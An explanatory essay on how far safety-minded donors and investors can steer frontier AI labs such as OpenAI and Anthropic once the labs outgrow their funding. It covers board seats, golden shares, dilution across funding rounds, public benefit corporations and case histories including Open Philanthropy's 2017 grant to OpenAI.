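# Can a safety organisation steer a frontier AI lab it helped fund once the lab pulls ahead?

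## What a funder can hold over an AI lab

A frontier lab is a company that builds AI models that are among the most capable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and each had early backers who worried about AI's dangers. A safety funder is a person or organisation that donates to or invests in such a lab mainly to make AI development safer. Some only want particular research done, while others expect the lab to become powerful and want a say in what it does then.

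Founders will agree to most of a funder's terms when they are short of money and have no other offers. The funder will want to use those terms years later, when the founders have plenty of money and a great deal to lose. Gratitude and old friendships may still influence the founders by then, but the funder can go to court only over a control right, which is a legally binding power to decide, appoint, veto or be informed.

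A funder steers a lab when it changes what the lab does on an important decision, against the wishes of the lab's managers or other investors. Giving advice that the managers were going to take anyway may be useful, but it does not count as steering.

### When a lab has pulled ahead

A lab has pulled ahead of its funder once it has replaced the funder's money with other revenue or capital, its models are at the frontier, and rivals would gladly hire its staff. Each of these changes takes away something the funder could bargain with.

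Money is a funder's most visible leverage, but managers with bills as large as Anthropic's will not change their plans to secure a foundation's next grant. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand by the time it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A donor who had put in $10 million at the start would have supplied about 0.007 per cent of the money raised. The filing also disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure, as Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*.

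Once a lab reaches the frontier, its managers have a new argument against pausing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how managers who pause while others continue could lose years of work and their place in the race without making the world any safer. Whether or not the argument is right in a given case, the funder will hear it whenever a delay is proposed, and needs a right that works even when the managers believe it.

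Staff whom rivals would hire have power that no contract gives them. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back in four days (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Employees who own shares also have a personal financial stake in the company's growth. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) surveys critics who say that a board with a social mission ends up having to placate founders and equity-paid staff, among others.

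### Four things steering can mean

People who negotiate with labs tend to talk about "influence" as if it were one thing. It is at least four, and they come at very different prices:

- **Being informed:** learning what the lab has built, what its tests found and what it plans, early enough to act.
- **Stopping a release:** keeping a particular model from reaching users, or pulling it back.
- **Replacing leaders:** dismissing the chief executive or changing the board.
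- **Directing money:** deciding what the lab spends on, or where its profits go.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count the first of these powers as control at all. Their definition requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent the action while doing so can still change the outcome. They observe that outside evaluators of frontier models can look and warn but can't stop the action. Still, the other powers depend on information, since a veto over releases is of little use to a funder that learns of a release only after it has happened.

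### How a company is controlled

A company raises money by issuing shares, which normally carry a claim on the profits and a vote. Shareholders elect the directors but do not run the business themselves, as the corporate-law casebook on H2O explains. The directors, acting as a board, manage the company or oversee those who do, and they hire and fire the chief executive. The executives decide nearly everything else, usually including when to release a model.

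Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, like most venture-backed American firms, so Delaware's rules matter most here. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board normally acts by majority vote of the directors present, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director. An investor with a tenth of the votes and no special terms therefore cannot control the company alone.

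Special terms go in the certificate of incorporation, or charter, the company's founding document. The charter can give one class of shares its own directors, whom only that class can remove without cause. It can also give a director more than one vote, or move some of the board's powers to someone else. The law therefore allows a safety funder to decide on model releases, if the founders agree to it. The charter is the only standard venture document that a company files with a government agency, according to the law firm Gesmer. To amend it, the board proposes a change and the shareholders vote.

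The voting rights attached to a funder's shares matter more than the percentage of the company it owns, because different classes of shares can carry different voting and economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two kinds of shares that have votes but no economic value. One lets a trust elect most of the board, and the other, a single share, gives the founders' company 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Business partners mostly hold shares with the same economic rights as the public's but no ordinary vote.

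Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Under the business judgment rule, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls the centrepiece of its corporate law, a court will not second-guess directors who have no conflict of interest, inform themselves and act in good faith, even if their decision turns out badly. A director appointed by a funder owes these duties to the whole company and owes the funder no special obedience. A shareholder with a right to refuse consent has more freedom. According to the notes to the National Venture Capital Association's template charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, an investor's director must consider all stockholders, but an investor may generally use a consent right in its own economic interest. At an ordinary company, a safety funder's director therefore has to defend halting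 a launch as good for the company, while the funder can generally refuse consent as a shareholder without having to show that.

**Grants and equity.** A grant is a gift with conditions. The donor gets no shares or shareholder votes, so its influence comes from the grant agreement, which may include a stated purpose, reporting requirements, payment in instalments and occasionally a board seat. Once the lab has spent the last instalment, the donor has little left to enforce. An equity investor buys shares and keeps their votes until it sells them or their terms change. It also gets a stake in the profits, which creates a conflict of interest for a safety funder, since the decisions it may want to block are the ones that would make it richer.

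Outside investors typically buy convertible preferred stock, while founders and employees hold common stock, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025). Preferred stock has its own payout terms and can be converted into common stock. It usually also carries protective provisions, which bar the company from certain actions unless a specified class of shareholders agrees.

The NVCA template shows what venture investors think is worth protecting. The company needs consent from a set proportion of the preferred holders to merge or wind up, change the charter to their disadvantage, issue shares that rank equal or senior to theirs, pay dividends, borrow heavily or change the size of the board. The template also has an optional clause about cryptocurrency tokens, but nothing about releasing a product, starting a training run or cutting a safety team. A safety funder who accepts the standard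 list therefore has a veto over finance and corporate structure only, and may not have even that. If the required proportion is a simple majority, later and larger investors can give consent over the early funder's objection.

The template's footnotes also describe how such vetoes have failed in court. In a 2019 case, a Delaware judge found that a veto did not apply to a merger that turned the preferred stock into common stock of a new holding company. In 2010, another declined to unwind a company's issue of promissory notes in breach of an investor's consent right, because money damages would compensate the investor. Lawyers now add wording that covers mergers and makes any forbidden act void from the start. This wording matters more to a safety funder than to a venture capitalist, who invests to make money and can at least receive it as damages.

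**Public benefit corporations.** A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected. An existing company becomes one by amending its charter. In July 2026 a Delaware court held, for the first time in a written decision, that PBC directors need not pursue the highest price for stockholders when control of the company changes hands (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). Stockholders had sued a student lender that was short of cash, and lost, after it accepted a rescue that let two of its own lenders raise their holding from about 25 per cent of the common stock to nearly 85.

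That ruling helps directors who want to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors' informed and disinterested decision stands unless no person of sound judgment would approve it, and they owe no duty to the members of the public named in the company's stated purpose. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against that purpose, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

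**A nonprofit that owns a company.** A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors often choose their own successors, and state officials enforce its charitable purpose. If it holds the shares that elect a company's board, it stays in control however much money others put in. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns 26 per cent of OpenAI's business and appoints every director. The general idea is old, but Fried and Reiter argue that the AI version is new. Bosch and Patagonia have mission-minded owners and no outside investors. Novo Nordisk has outside investors, but their aims fit well with those of its controlling foundation. They know of only three firms where people pursuing a mission could override investors with sharply different interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's. Donors to the nonprofit don't share this power, because funding a charity doesn't give them a vote in it.

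**What an IPO ends.** An initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, ends most of an early investor's privileges. In the model investors' rights agreement from NVCA (2025), the rights to receive accounts, inspect the company, send an observer to board meetings and buy enough new shares to keep one's percentage all end immediately before the offering. Preferred stock normally converts into common stock at the same time, which ends the vetoes and board seats that depended on it. The law firm Nixon Peabody fairly describes the investors' contractual rights as "transitional tools". A lab's lawyers can write shares that survive a listing, as Anthropic's did, but someone has to ask for them. A listing also makes it cheaper to sue over the directors' balancing duty. Before it, an investor needs 2% of the shares, which costs $2 billion in a PBC worth $100 billion;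 afterwards, $2 million of shares is enough.

### What each kind of steering takes

A funder needs more than the standard terms to stay informed. The NVCA agreement covers financial statements, the budget and visits to the premises, but the company may withhold trade secrets and send an observer out of any discussion likely to cause it competitive harm. At a frontier lab, that exclusion could cover most discussions of what the next model can do. The funder's agreement would have to list test results, incident reports and a fixed number of days' notice before a release. The funder would also need permission to act on what it learns, because the standard confidentiality clause lets an investor use the company's secrets only to monitor its investment and make decisions about it.

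To stop a release, a funder needs either a board majority willing to do it or a written veto that covers releases. Even with a majority, the decision may never come before the board. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards and the chief executive or a delegate decides, although the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a launch. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that such decisions go to the board.

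To replace a lab's leaders, a funder needs a majority of the board or enough votes to elect one. A single seat only lets it take part in board discussions. The funder also needs a successor whom the staff will work for, which a charter can't guarantee.

A protective provision can let a funder block a loan or a dividend, but it can't force the lab to spend more on safety research. For that, the funder needs a contract that specifies a sum or a formula, an unpaid instalment it can withhold, or control of the budget, which again requires a majority of the board.

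### The tools

Five instruments come up repeatedly in these negotiations, including golden shares and staged money. A golden share has little or no economic value but carries a special power, such as a veto or the right to appoint directors. Staged money is funding that arrives in instalments, on set dates or when the company reaches set milestones. Venture investors use it routinely enough that NVCA added standard wording for it in October 2025.

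| Tool | What it controls | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | One vote on whatever reaches the board, and sight of the board's papers | The shareholders who elect that seat; an IPO usually ends it if it belongs to preferred stock |
| Written purpose | What directors must weigh; it permits a costly safety decision but does not compel one | The board and shareholders together, by amending the charter |
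| Golden share | Only the decisions or appointments that the charter attaches to it | Normally nobody without the holder's consent, unless the charter lets a large majority of investors override it or a restructuring rewrites it |
| Narrow contract | One promised thing, such as access to models or a fixed payment | Both parties by agreement; in practice the lab alone, if it would rather pay damages than perform |
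| Staged money | The next instalment and the conditions on it | Anyone who offers the lab the same money without the conditions |

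## Estimating how fast a funder's leverage shrinks

Most of the standard terms offered to a safety funder come from venture capital. Venture capitalists want control mainly to step in when a company is failing, and they give most of it up once the company does well and their shares have multiplied in value. A safety funder who signs the same terms will therefore have the most power over a lab that is failing.

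### Control for when things go badly

*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) sets out the basic reasoning with a model of an entrepreneur who has no money and an investor who has plenty. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also values non-financial benefits, such as the satisfaction of running the project. No contract can cover every decision the company will face, so the two must agree in advance on who will decide.

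Suppose the company does badly, and selling it would bring in $8 million while carrying on would bring in $3 million. The founder would rather carry on, but has no money to compensate the investor for the $5 million difference. An investor who foresees this may refuse to invest without the right to force a sale. If the company does well, carrying on usually suits them both, so the investor loses little by letting the founder decide.

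The founder therefore keeps control unless the project does badly, in which case control passes to the investor, much as a mortgage lender can take the house only if the borrower stops paying. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, explain that in the model this arrangement suits moderately attractive projects. A founder whose project will easily repay its backers should keep control throughout, and one whose project can barely repay them should give it up from the start. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, a comment on the original article, showed that the result about shifting control needs an additional condition, so it doesn't hold for every deal the model describes, although real contracts fit it fairly well.

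Kaplan and Stromberg obtained those contracts from 14 venture capital firms. The contracts cover 213 investments in 119 companies between December 1986 and April 1999. For each investment, the two economists recorded who held the claims on profits, the board seats, the votes and the right to be paid first in a liquidation, and which of these rights depended on later events. The sample may slightly favour successful companies, because the economists already had a relationship with the firms and a quarter of the companies had gone public by the end of 1999.

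In 18 per cent of the financings, the investors would gain control of the board if the company got into trouble. One contract gave them three more board seats if the company's net worth fell below a set level, and another gave them voting control if its earnings did. Investors lost rights when the company did well. In 95 per cent of the financings, their preferred stock automatically became common stock when the company went public, which ended their special board, voting and liquidation rights. This usually required a high enough share price, typically three times what the investors had paid.

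A venture capitalist who has tripled their money can accept losing influence as the company succeeds, because they can sell their shares. A safety funder starts to worry at about the same point. A lab that runs out of money won't train a dangerous model, so control of it is worth very little to a funder trying to prevent one. In Aghion and Bolton's terms, the safety funder is more like the entrepreneur than the investor, because both care about something besides money. Safety is mostly at stake when the lab is doing well and its founders no longer need the funder's money.

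So while the lab is still short of money, the funder has to secure the rights it will need if the lab succeeds, and it should expect to give something in return. It could pay a higher price per share, or give up some of the protection against failure that a venture capitalist would insist on but a safety funder needs less.

### Founders have gained ground

Founders have become harder to bargain with since the 1990s. In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) used securities filings and a commercial database to reconstruct the boards of 7,780 American startups financed between 2002 and 2017. The share of boards that venture capitalists controlled after the second round fell from 60 per cent among startups that first raised venture money in 2003 to about 25 per cent among those that first did so in 2013.

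Ewens and Malenko also found evidence for one explanation of the change, that founders who needed less money from investors gave them less control. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power, which meant some kinds of startup no longer had to buy their own servers. Venture capitalists became significantly less likely to control the board in the industries that benefited most than in other industries.

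Frontier labs need more money than any startups before them, which should give their investors more control, but competition to invest seems to have outweighed this so far. According to the law firm Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), founders in the most sought-after AI deals get a board majority, ten votes per share, and vetoes of their own. Investors' vetoes have narrowed, and some now cover a sale of the company only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of the money invested.

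Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, reportedly went further when it was seven months old. According to Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025), a proposed $2 billion investment would give Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined. The founding team's shares would carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares.

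One investor told Fortune that such a structure was rare and unlikely to spread, and Goodwin says that founder-friendly terms remain limited to a small part of the market. This rarity is of little help to a safety funder, because the frontier labs are in that part. Kampmann, in *The political economy of venture capital*, found that a small group of new venture firms helped to spread founder control in the technology industry because offering it won them deals over established rivals. A safety funder that asks for a veto may be competing with investors who are willing to invest without one.

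Founders' rights also tend to last. An IPO that ends early investors' vetoes can leave the founders' extra votes in place. Goodwin points out that the founders of Google, Facebook and Snap still have the control they secured before listing. Open MIC's investor brief, *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI*, quotes a Reuters report that SpaceX was telling investors before its listing that nobody could dismiss Elon Musk without his consent.

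Investors as a group still gain power while a company remains private. Ewens and Malenko found that venture capitalists controlled 62 per cent of boards by the fourth funding round. But that control belongs to whoever supplied the money, and by then most of it has come from investors other than the first funder. After the second round, an independent director, who represents neither the founders nor the investors, often has the deciding vote. When that arrangement ended, investors took control 85 per cent of the time. A safety funder who hopes to steer the company through such a director may have only one or two rounds to do it.

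### Staff can leave

A control right over a lab covers what the company owns, including its models, code and computers, but not the people who know how to build the next model. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991) builds an economic model around this problem. "Human capital" means people's skills and knowledge, and it is inalienable because nobody can permanently sign it over to an investor. If the entrepreneur walks out, the investor can seize only the equipment and other assets.

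In one example, a project earns 10 in each of two periods, and the entrepreneur has agreed to pay the investor 8 each time. The project's equipment is worth nothing without the entrepreneur, who can threaten to quit after the first period. The two then renegotiate, and the investor gets 5 of the second 10, despite having a valid contract for 8. The investor would do better if the equipment were worth more without the entrepreneur.

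Investors try to discourage founders from leaving. In 41 per cent of the financings in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, founders earned their shares over time and forfeited some if they left early. About 70 per cent barred founders from working for a competitor. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most such bans, and a star researcher's new backers can easily compensate them for some forfeited shares.

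Anthropic began with such a departure. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, and by May of that year it had $124 million, according to a headline that Goodwin cites. About four years after its founding, it was earning revenue at $1 billion a year. Any rights OpenAI's early donors had negotiated with OpenAI gave them no vote or board seat at Anthropic. A safety funder might have welcomed the move, since Anthropic presented itself as the more cautious lab, but it would have had to pay again for a say there. OpenAI also now had another serious rival, which made it harder to persuade OpenAI's managers to slow down.

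The founders of Mechanize moved in a direction many safety funders would like much less. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, started in 2022 with seven founders, including Tamay Besiroglu. According to *Announcing Epoch*, it worked closely with Open Philanthropy, then a leading funder of AI safety research. Three years later Besiroglu started Mechanize with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) said the company would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. Its backers included the technology investors Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Patrick Collison.

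The reaction was angry. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor, and that another critic accused Epoch of having fed its research into the development of more capable AI. Defenders replied that the three had never hidden their doubts about the usual arguments for AI risk. Whether they broke faith depends on what they had promised. A grant agreement can bind the organisation that receives the money and set who owns the results, but it can't stop researchers from changing their minds or using what they have learned in their next job. Epoch is a research group and has never been a frontier lab, but a funder's contract with a lab has the same limits.

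Starting a frontier lab has become much more expensive since 2021. By Hart and Moore's reasoning, this should strengthen whoever controls the existing labs, because the computers and finished models that departing staff must leave behind are worth more. Thinking Machines is evidence against this, since many of its founding team came from OpenAI and investors were willing to pay to replace what they had left behind. Staff can also get their way just by threatening to leave, as most of OpenAI's employees did in a letter of November 2023.

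### A stake through five rounds

Suppose a safety funder pays $30 million for 25 per cent of a new lab, and every share carries one vote. The lab spends $20 million a year, half of it from the funder, so the funder's money will last three years. The funder has one of the five board seats. It has also persuaded the founders to put a safety clause in the charter. Shareholders can change the clause only with 85 per cent of the votes, so anyone with more than 15 per cent can block a change.

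The lab then raises money in five rounds by issuing new shares, which make up 20, 20, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of the company in turn. The funder buys none of them. Its stake suffers dilution, which is the fall in a holder's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. A round that sells 20 per cent of the company leaves every earlier holder with 80 per cent of its previous percentage, so the calculation is:

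25% × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 11.0%

In the table, the lab raises capital every 1.6 years, as Ewens and Malenko note most startups do. A successful lab would probably raise it more often. The last column shows what would happen if the funder had instead given the $30 million as a grant, in three yearly instalments starting at signing.

| Stage | Years since signing | Funder's stake | Can it block a change to the safety clause? | If a grant: money still unpaid |
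|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 0 | 25% | Yes | $20 million |
| Round 1 (sells 20%) | 1.6 | 20% | Yes | $10 million |
| Round 2 (sells 20%) | 3.2 | 16% | Yes, by one point | None |
| Round 3 (sells 15%) | 4.8 | 13.6% | No | None |
| Round 4 (sells 10%) | 6.4 | 12.2% | No | None |
| Round 5 (sells 10%) | 8.0 | 11.0% | No | None |

The funder loses its veto in the third round, less than five years after signing. This happens just because the lab sells shares, without anyone breaking a promise or outvoting the funder. The funder will probably be glad that the lab can sell them. The 85 per cent threshold is also generous, because the funder would never have had a veto if a simple majority could change the clause.

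By the fifth round, the board has grown from five seats to nine. The funder still has one seat, but it now needs the support of four other directors to win a vote, instead of two. Its financial leverage has almost vanished. The lab spends $5 billion a year, so another $10 million would be 0.2 per cent of its budget, or less than a day's spending. A funder that tracked only its percentage stake, which has a little more than halved, would badly underestimate its loss of influence.

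The funder could have kept its 25 per cent stake by buying a quarter of the new shares in every round, a right that standard venture terms often give investors. Few foundations could afford to do this. If the fifth round raised $5 billion, a quarter of it would cost $1.25 billion, more than 40 times the original investment.

Several things could make the decline faster. The example gives every share one vote, but founders in the most competitive deals typically get ten votes per share. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) puts the median founding team's holding at about 56 per cent by the seed round, usually a startup's first sizeable one. If this lab's founders held 56 per cent of the shares with ten votes each, the funder's 25 per cent would carry about 4 per cent of the votes, and it would have no veto even on the day it signed. New investors may also insist on changing the old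 terms or adding their own. Kaplan and Stromberg found that the parties renegotiated something from an earlier round in about 30 per cent of later rounds, and they thought their incomplete data understated the true figure.

The donor's leverage runs out sooner than the shareholder's, because the donor can bargain only with money it hasn't yet paid. At signing, it has $20 million left to pay, a full year's budget, so the founders will listen carefully. By the first funding round, it has $10 million left. If the lab has just raised $100 million from other people, its managers can afford to lose the last instalment rather than accept a condition they dislike. By the second round, the donor has nothing left to withhold. It may still have a board seat if the grant agreement promised one, but it has no shares to vote when that seat is filled.

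The donor also has no shares to sell. At the fifth-round valuation, the shareholder's remaining 11 per cent would be worth about $5.5 billion, which could pay for a lot of safety research elsewhere. For some funders, that may be a better reason to buy shares than influence over the lab. It also gives them a strong reason not to disrupt the lab's next sale of stock.

### Rights that do not depend on a percentage

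Founders have shown how to avoid this decline. A single share gives Anthropic's founders their majority on general matters, and it will keep its weight however many shares the company sells to others. *Misalignment Under the Radar*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reviews nine arrangements that can separate control from ownership, including side agreements with favoured shareholders, golden shares and caps on one holder's votes. The article treats these arrangements as a danger to other investors, and a lab's later investors may well object to a safety funder's special rights for the same reason.

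In the example, the funder could have asked for a separate class of share that only it held, with the right to veto changes to the safety clause. That right would be as strong with an 11 per cent stake as with 25 per cent. The founders would be much more likely to grant it at signing than after the second round. The charter would also have to exempt the share from the usual conversion at an IPO.

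A funder could reverse the venture capitalist's arrangement and ask for rights that begin when the lab succeeds, for instance when its revenue passes $1 billion or a model reaches an agreed score on a test of dangerous abilities. Contracts can use triggers of this kind. In about 9 per cent of Kaplan and Stromberg's 213 financings, some right depended on a non-financial event, such as the approval of a new drug or the release of a new version of a product. But Ewens and Malenko point out that none of those contracts tied control of the board to non-financial performance. A trigger based on a test score would also be difficult to word, because the lab would normally run the test itself, and its managers would have a reason to keep the score just below the threshold.

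## Taking a board seat

A seat on a lab's board gives a safety funder a director who reads the board's papers, can question the chief executive and has one vote. The value of that vote depends on how many other directors there are and what they think. OpenAI had nine directors in mid-2021, so a director who wanted to overrule its managers needed four others to agree. By November 2023 it had six, and four of them were enough to dismiss Sam Altman.

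Directors also have a stronger right to information than shareholders. Delaware law lets any director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and a court can order the company to open them if it refuses. But the director's duties are to the company, so the funder can't assume that the director will share what they learn.

This problem came up in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, has four children with Musk and works for his company Neuralink. OpenAI portrayed her as an ally who kept doing Musk's bidding from inside the company, according to California Insider (2026). When a lawyer asked whether passing information to Musk had been part of her job as a director, she answered, "Certainly not." A safety funder's director has the same duty to protect a lab's secrets, even though the funder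 may have better reasons than a rival for wanting them.

A nonprofit's directors have more freedom to put safety first. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, testified that such directors owe the organisation care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said they may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing that mission. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit when its best-known safety funder joined the board.

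### Open Philanthropy at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, in three equal yearly payments. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

This was a lot of money for OpenAI at the time. Musk put in $38 million over its first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial. Altman testified that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $50 million from charitable donors. The Mendocino Voice reported that this was far less than Altman thought the mission required.

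Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It expected general support for OpenAI to do some good anyway, but it mainly wanted a part in the lab's approach to safety. It reasoned that if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. It also found planning ten years ahead very hard, and thought a close relationship with a leading lab would be useful in many possible futures.

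Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for more alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and for serious study of future policy problems. OpenAI had initially stressed distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them, though it expected new ones.

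Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI, the lab it was funding. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most suitable labs largely on the views of its technical advisers, but it did not say which ones.

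Karnofsky was on the board when it made its most important decision of those years, to approve a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity to investors. Musk had resigned as a director before then, in February 2018. Open Philanthropy's grant was soon a small part of OpenAI's funding.

The personal ties became a problem when some of OpenAI's researchers fell out with Altman. Before leaving to found Anthropic, they asked the board to remove him and failed, according to press reports that Willison quotes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Karnofsky was probably still a director, and by then he was married to Daniela Amodei, a future Anthropic founder. A director in that position has to judge a complaint from his own family or step aside, and stepping aside leaves the funder without a vote on who runs the lab.

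He left the board in 2021, reportedly because of the conflict of interest that Anthropic created. Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year, reportedly with his endorsement. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it had mentioned no right to choose his successor, and Toner did not represent the organisation. She resigned in November 2023, after Altman's return, according to Hetzner (2024). Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

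### What those involved thought later

Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, later wrote that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. He wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. By the definition used here, that is advice rather than steering unless the leaders then did something they would otherwise have refused to do.

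The seat may have achieved more than is publicly known. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, reportedly told people that it led to good changes she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements. This account is second-hand and can't be checked, and the same will be true of much of the evidence about any director. A funder that expects to justify a seat to its own donors should agree beforehand on what it may disclose.

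Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview with the podcaster Patel. He called OpenAI's overall effect on the world highly debatable, but said that taking part in its early decisions had been important and beneficial. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving.

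Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley came away much less confident in boards. In an article quoted by TIME, they wrote that society must not leave the roll-out of AI solely to private technology companies.

### What OpenAI's directors were told

Toner had been a director for about a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said in testimony reported by the Daily Journal. According to the live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), she had concluded that Altman wasn't motivated to help the board oversee him.

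Zilis testified that the whole board "voiced extreme concern" about a release made without any communication with it, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reported. McCauley said the nonprofit's directors were supposed to oversee the for-profit company beneath them but had little confidence that they could make informed decisions based on what they were told. The directors were also concerned that Altman had not disclosed potential conflicts of interest, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026).

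These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis has ties to Musk. When Altman was asked in court whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so," according to DW. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, though the outcome did not depend on how well informed the directors were. But the three accounts agree about ChatGPT. Zilis had also sent Altman a message of support after his dismissal, so she had not simply joined his opponents.

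OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and its managers may not have expected the release to matter much. That would make not telling the board more innocent, but no less worrying for a funder. If managers tell the board only about launches they consider important, directors won't hear about the ones managers underestimate. The right to inspect records doesn't solve this, because a director has to know there is something to look for.

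The directors did get information from other people. Toner said the events that led to Altman's dismissal began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, contacted her with serious concerns. McCauley said other senior leaders had also raised concerns. People inside a lab are more likely to take a complaint to someone who can vote on it than to an outside donor, and this may be the best evidence that a seat is worth having.

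### Investors at DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has tried to influence AI labs as an investor. He put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. His fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, and he served as a director. Tallinn could not have used that stake and his one board vote to prevent the 2014 sale that gave Google control of DeepMind.

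Tallinn also led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He told Semafor that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but that "Plan A failed". He complained of a gap between private concern about AI and public efforts to avoid doing anything about it. In other words, he had learned through his access as an investor that a lab's leaders were worried, but he had no way to make them act.

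Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board in its early years and left in 2024. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic released its first Claude models and took large investments from Google and Amazon while Muehlhauser was a director. Too little is publicly known about what he argued for to say whether he changed any of this.

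The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested more in Anthropic than the first investors did but got less say. Tallinn has written that FTX bought about $500 million of non-voting shares after the first round. That was about four times what the whole first round had raised. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its administrators sold the shares in 2024 to repay creditors. If the shares had carried votes or a board seat, a safety funder's influence could have passed to the highest bidder.

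### Is a seat at the table worth it?

People who favour taking a seat assume that the lab will exist with or without them, and they want its board to include someone who asks about safety. The seat might otherwise go to an investor who only wants growth. A director concerned with safety may hear of a dangerous plan while there is still time to change it, and will know the researchers and executives personally when a crisis comes. Open Philanthropy added that it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, so one well-judged intervention in ten years could justify the cost.

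Of these benefits, early warning has the weakest evidence. OpenAI's directors did not know in advance about the launch that did most to set off the commercial race in AI. The evidence for relationships is stronger, since the directors heard through them the complaints they acted on in 2023, but Karnofsky had also lost his seat because of close relationships. It is harder to tell whether relationships changed OpenAI's research. Christiano led its alignment work from 2017 to 2021, which fits what Karnofsky wanted, but Christiano was already there when Open Philanthropy made the grant.

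Critics object that a safety funder gives a lab its endorsement as well as its money. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was mainly getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A young researcher worried about AI could reasonably have taken this as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work. Open Philanthropy hoped that its association with a leading lab would make safety research more respectable, but the association could also improve the lab's reputation among people worried about safety.

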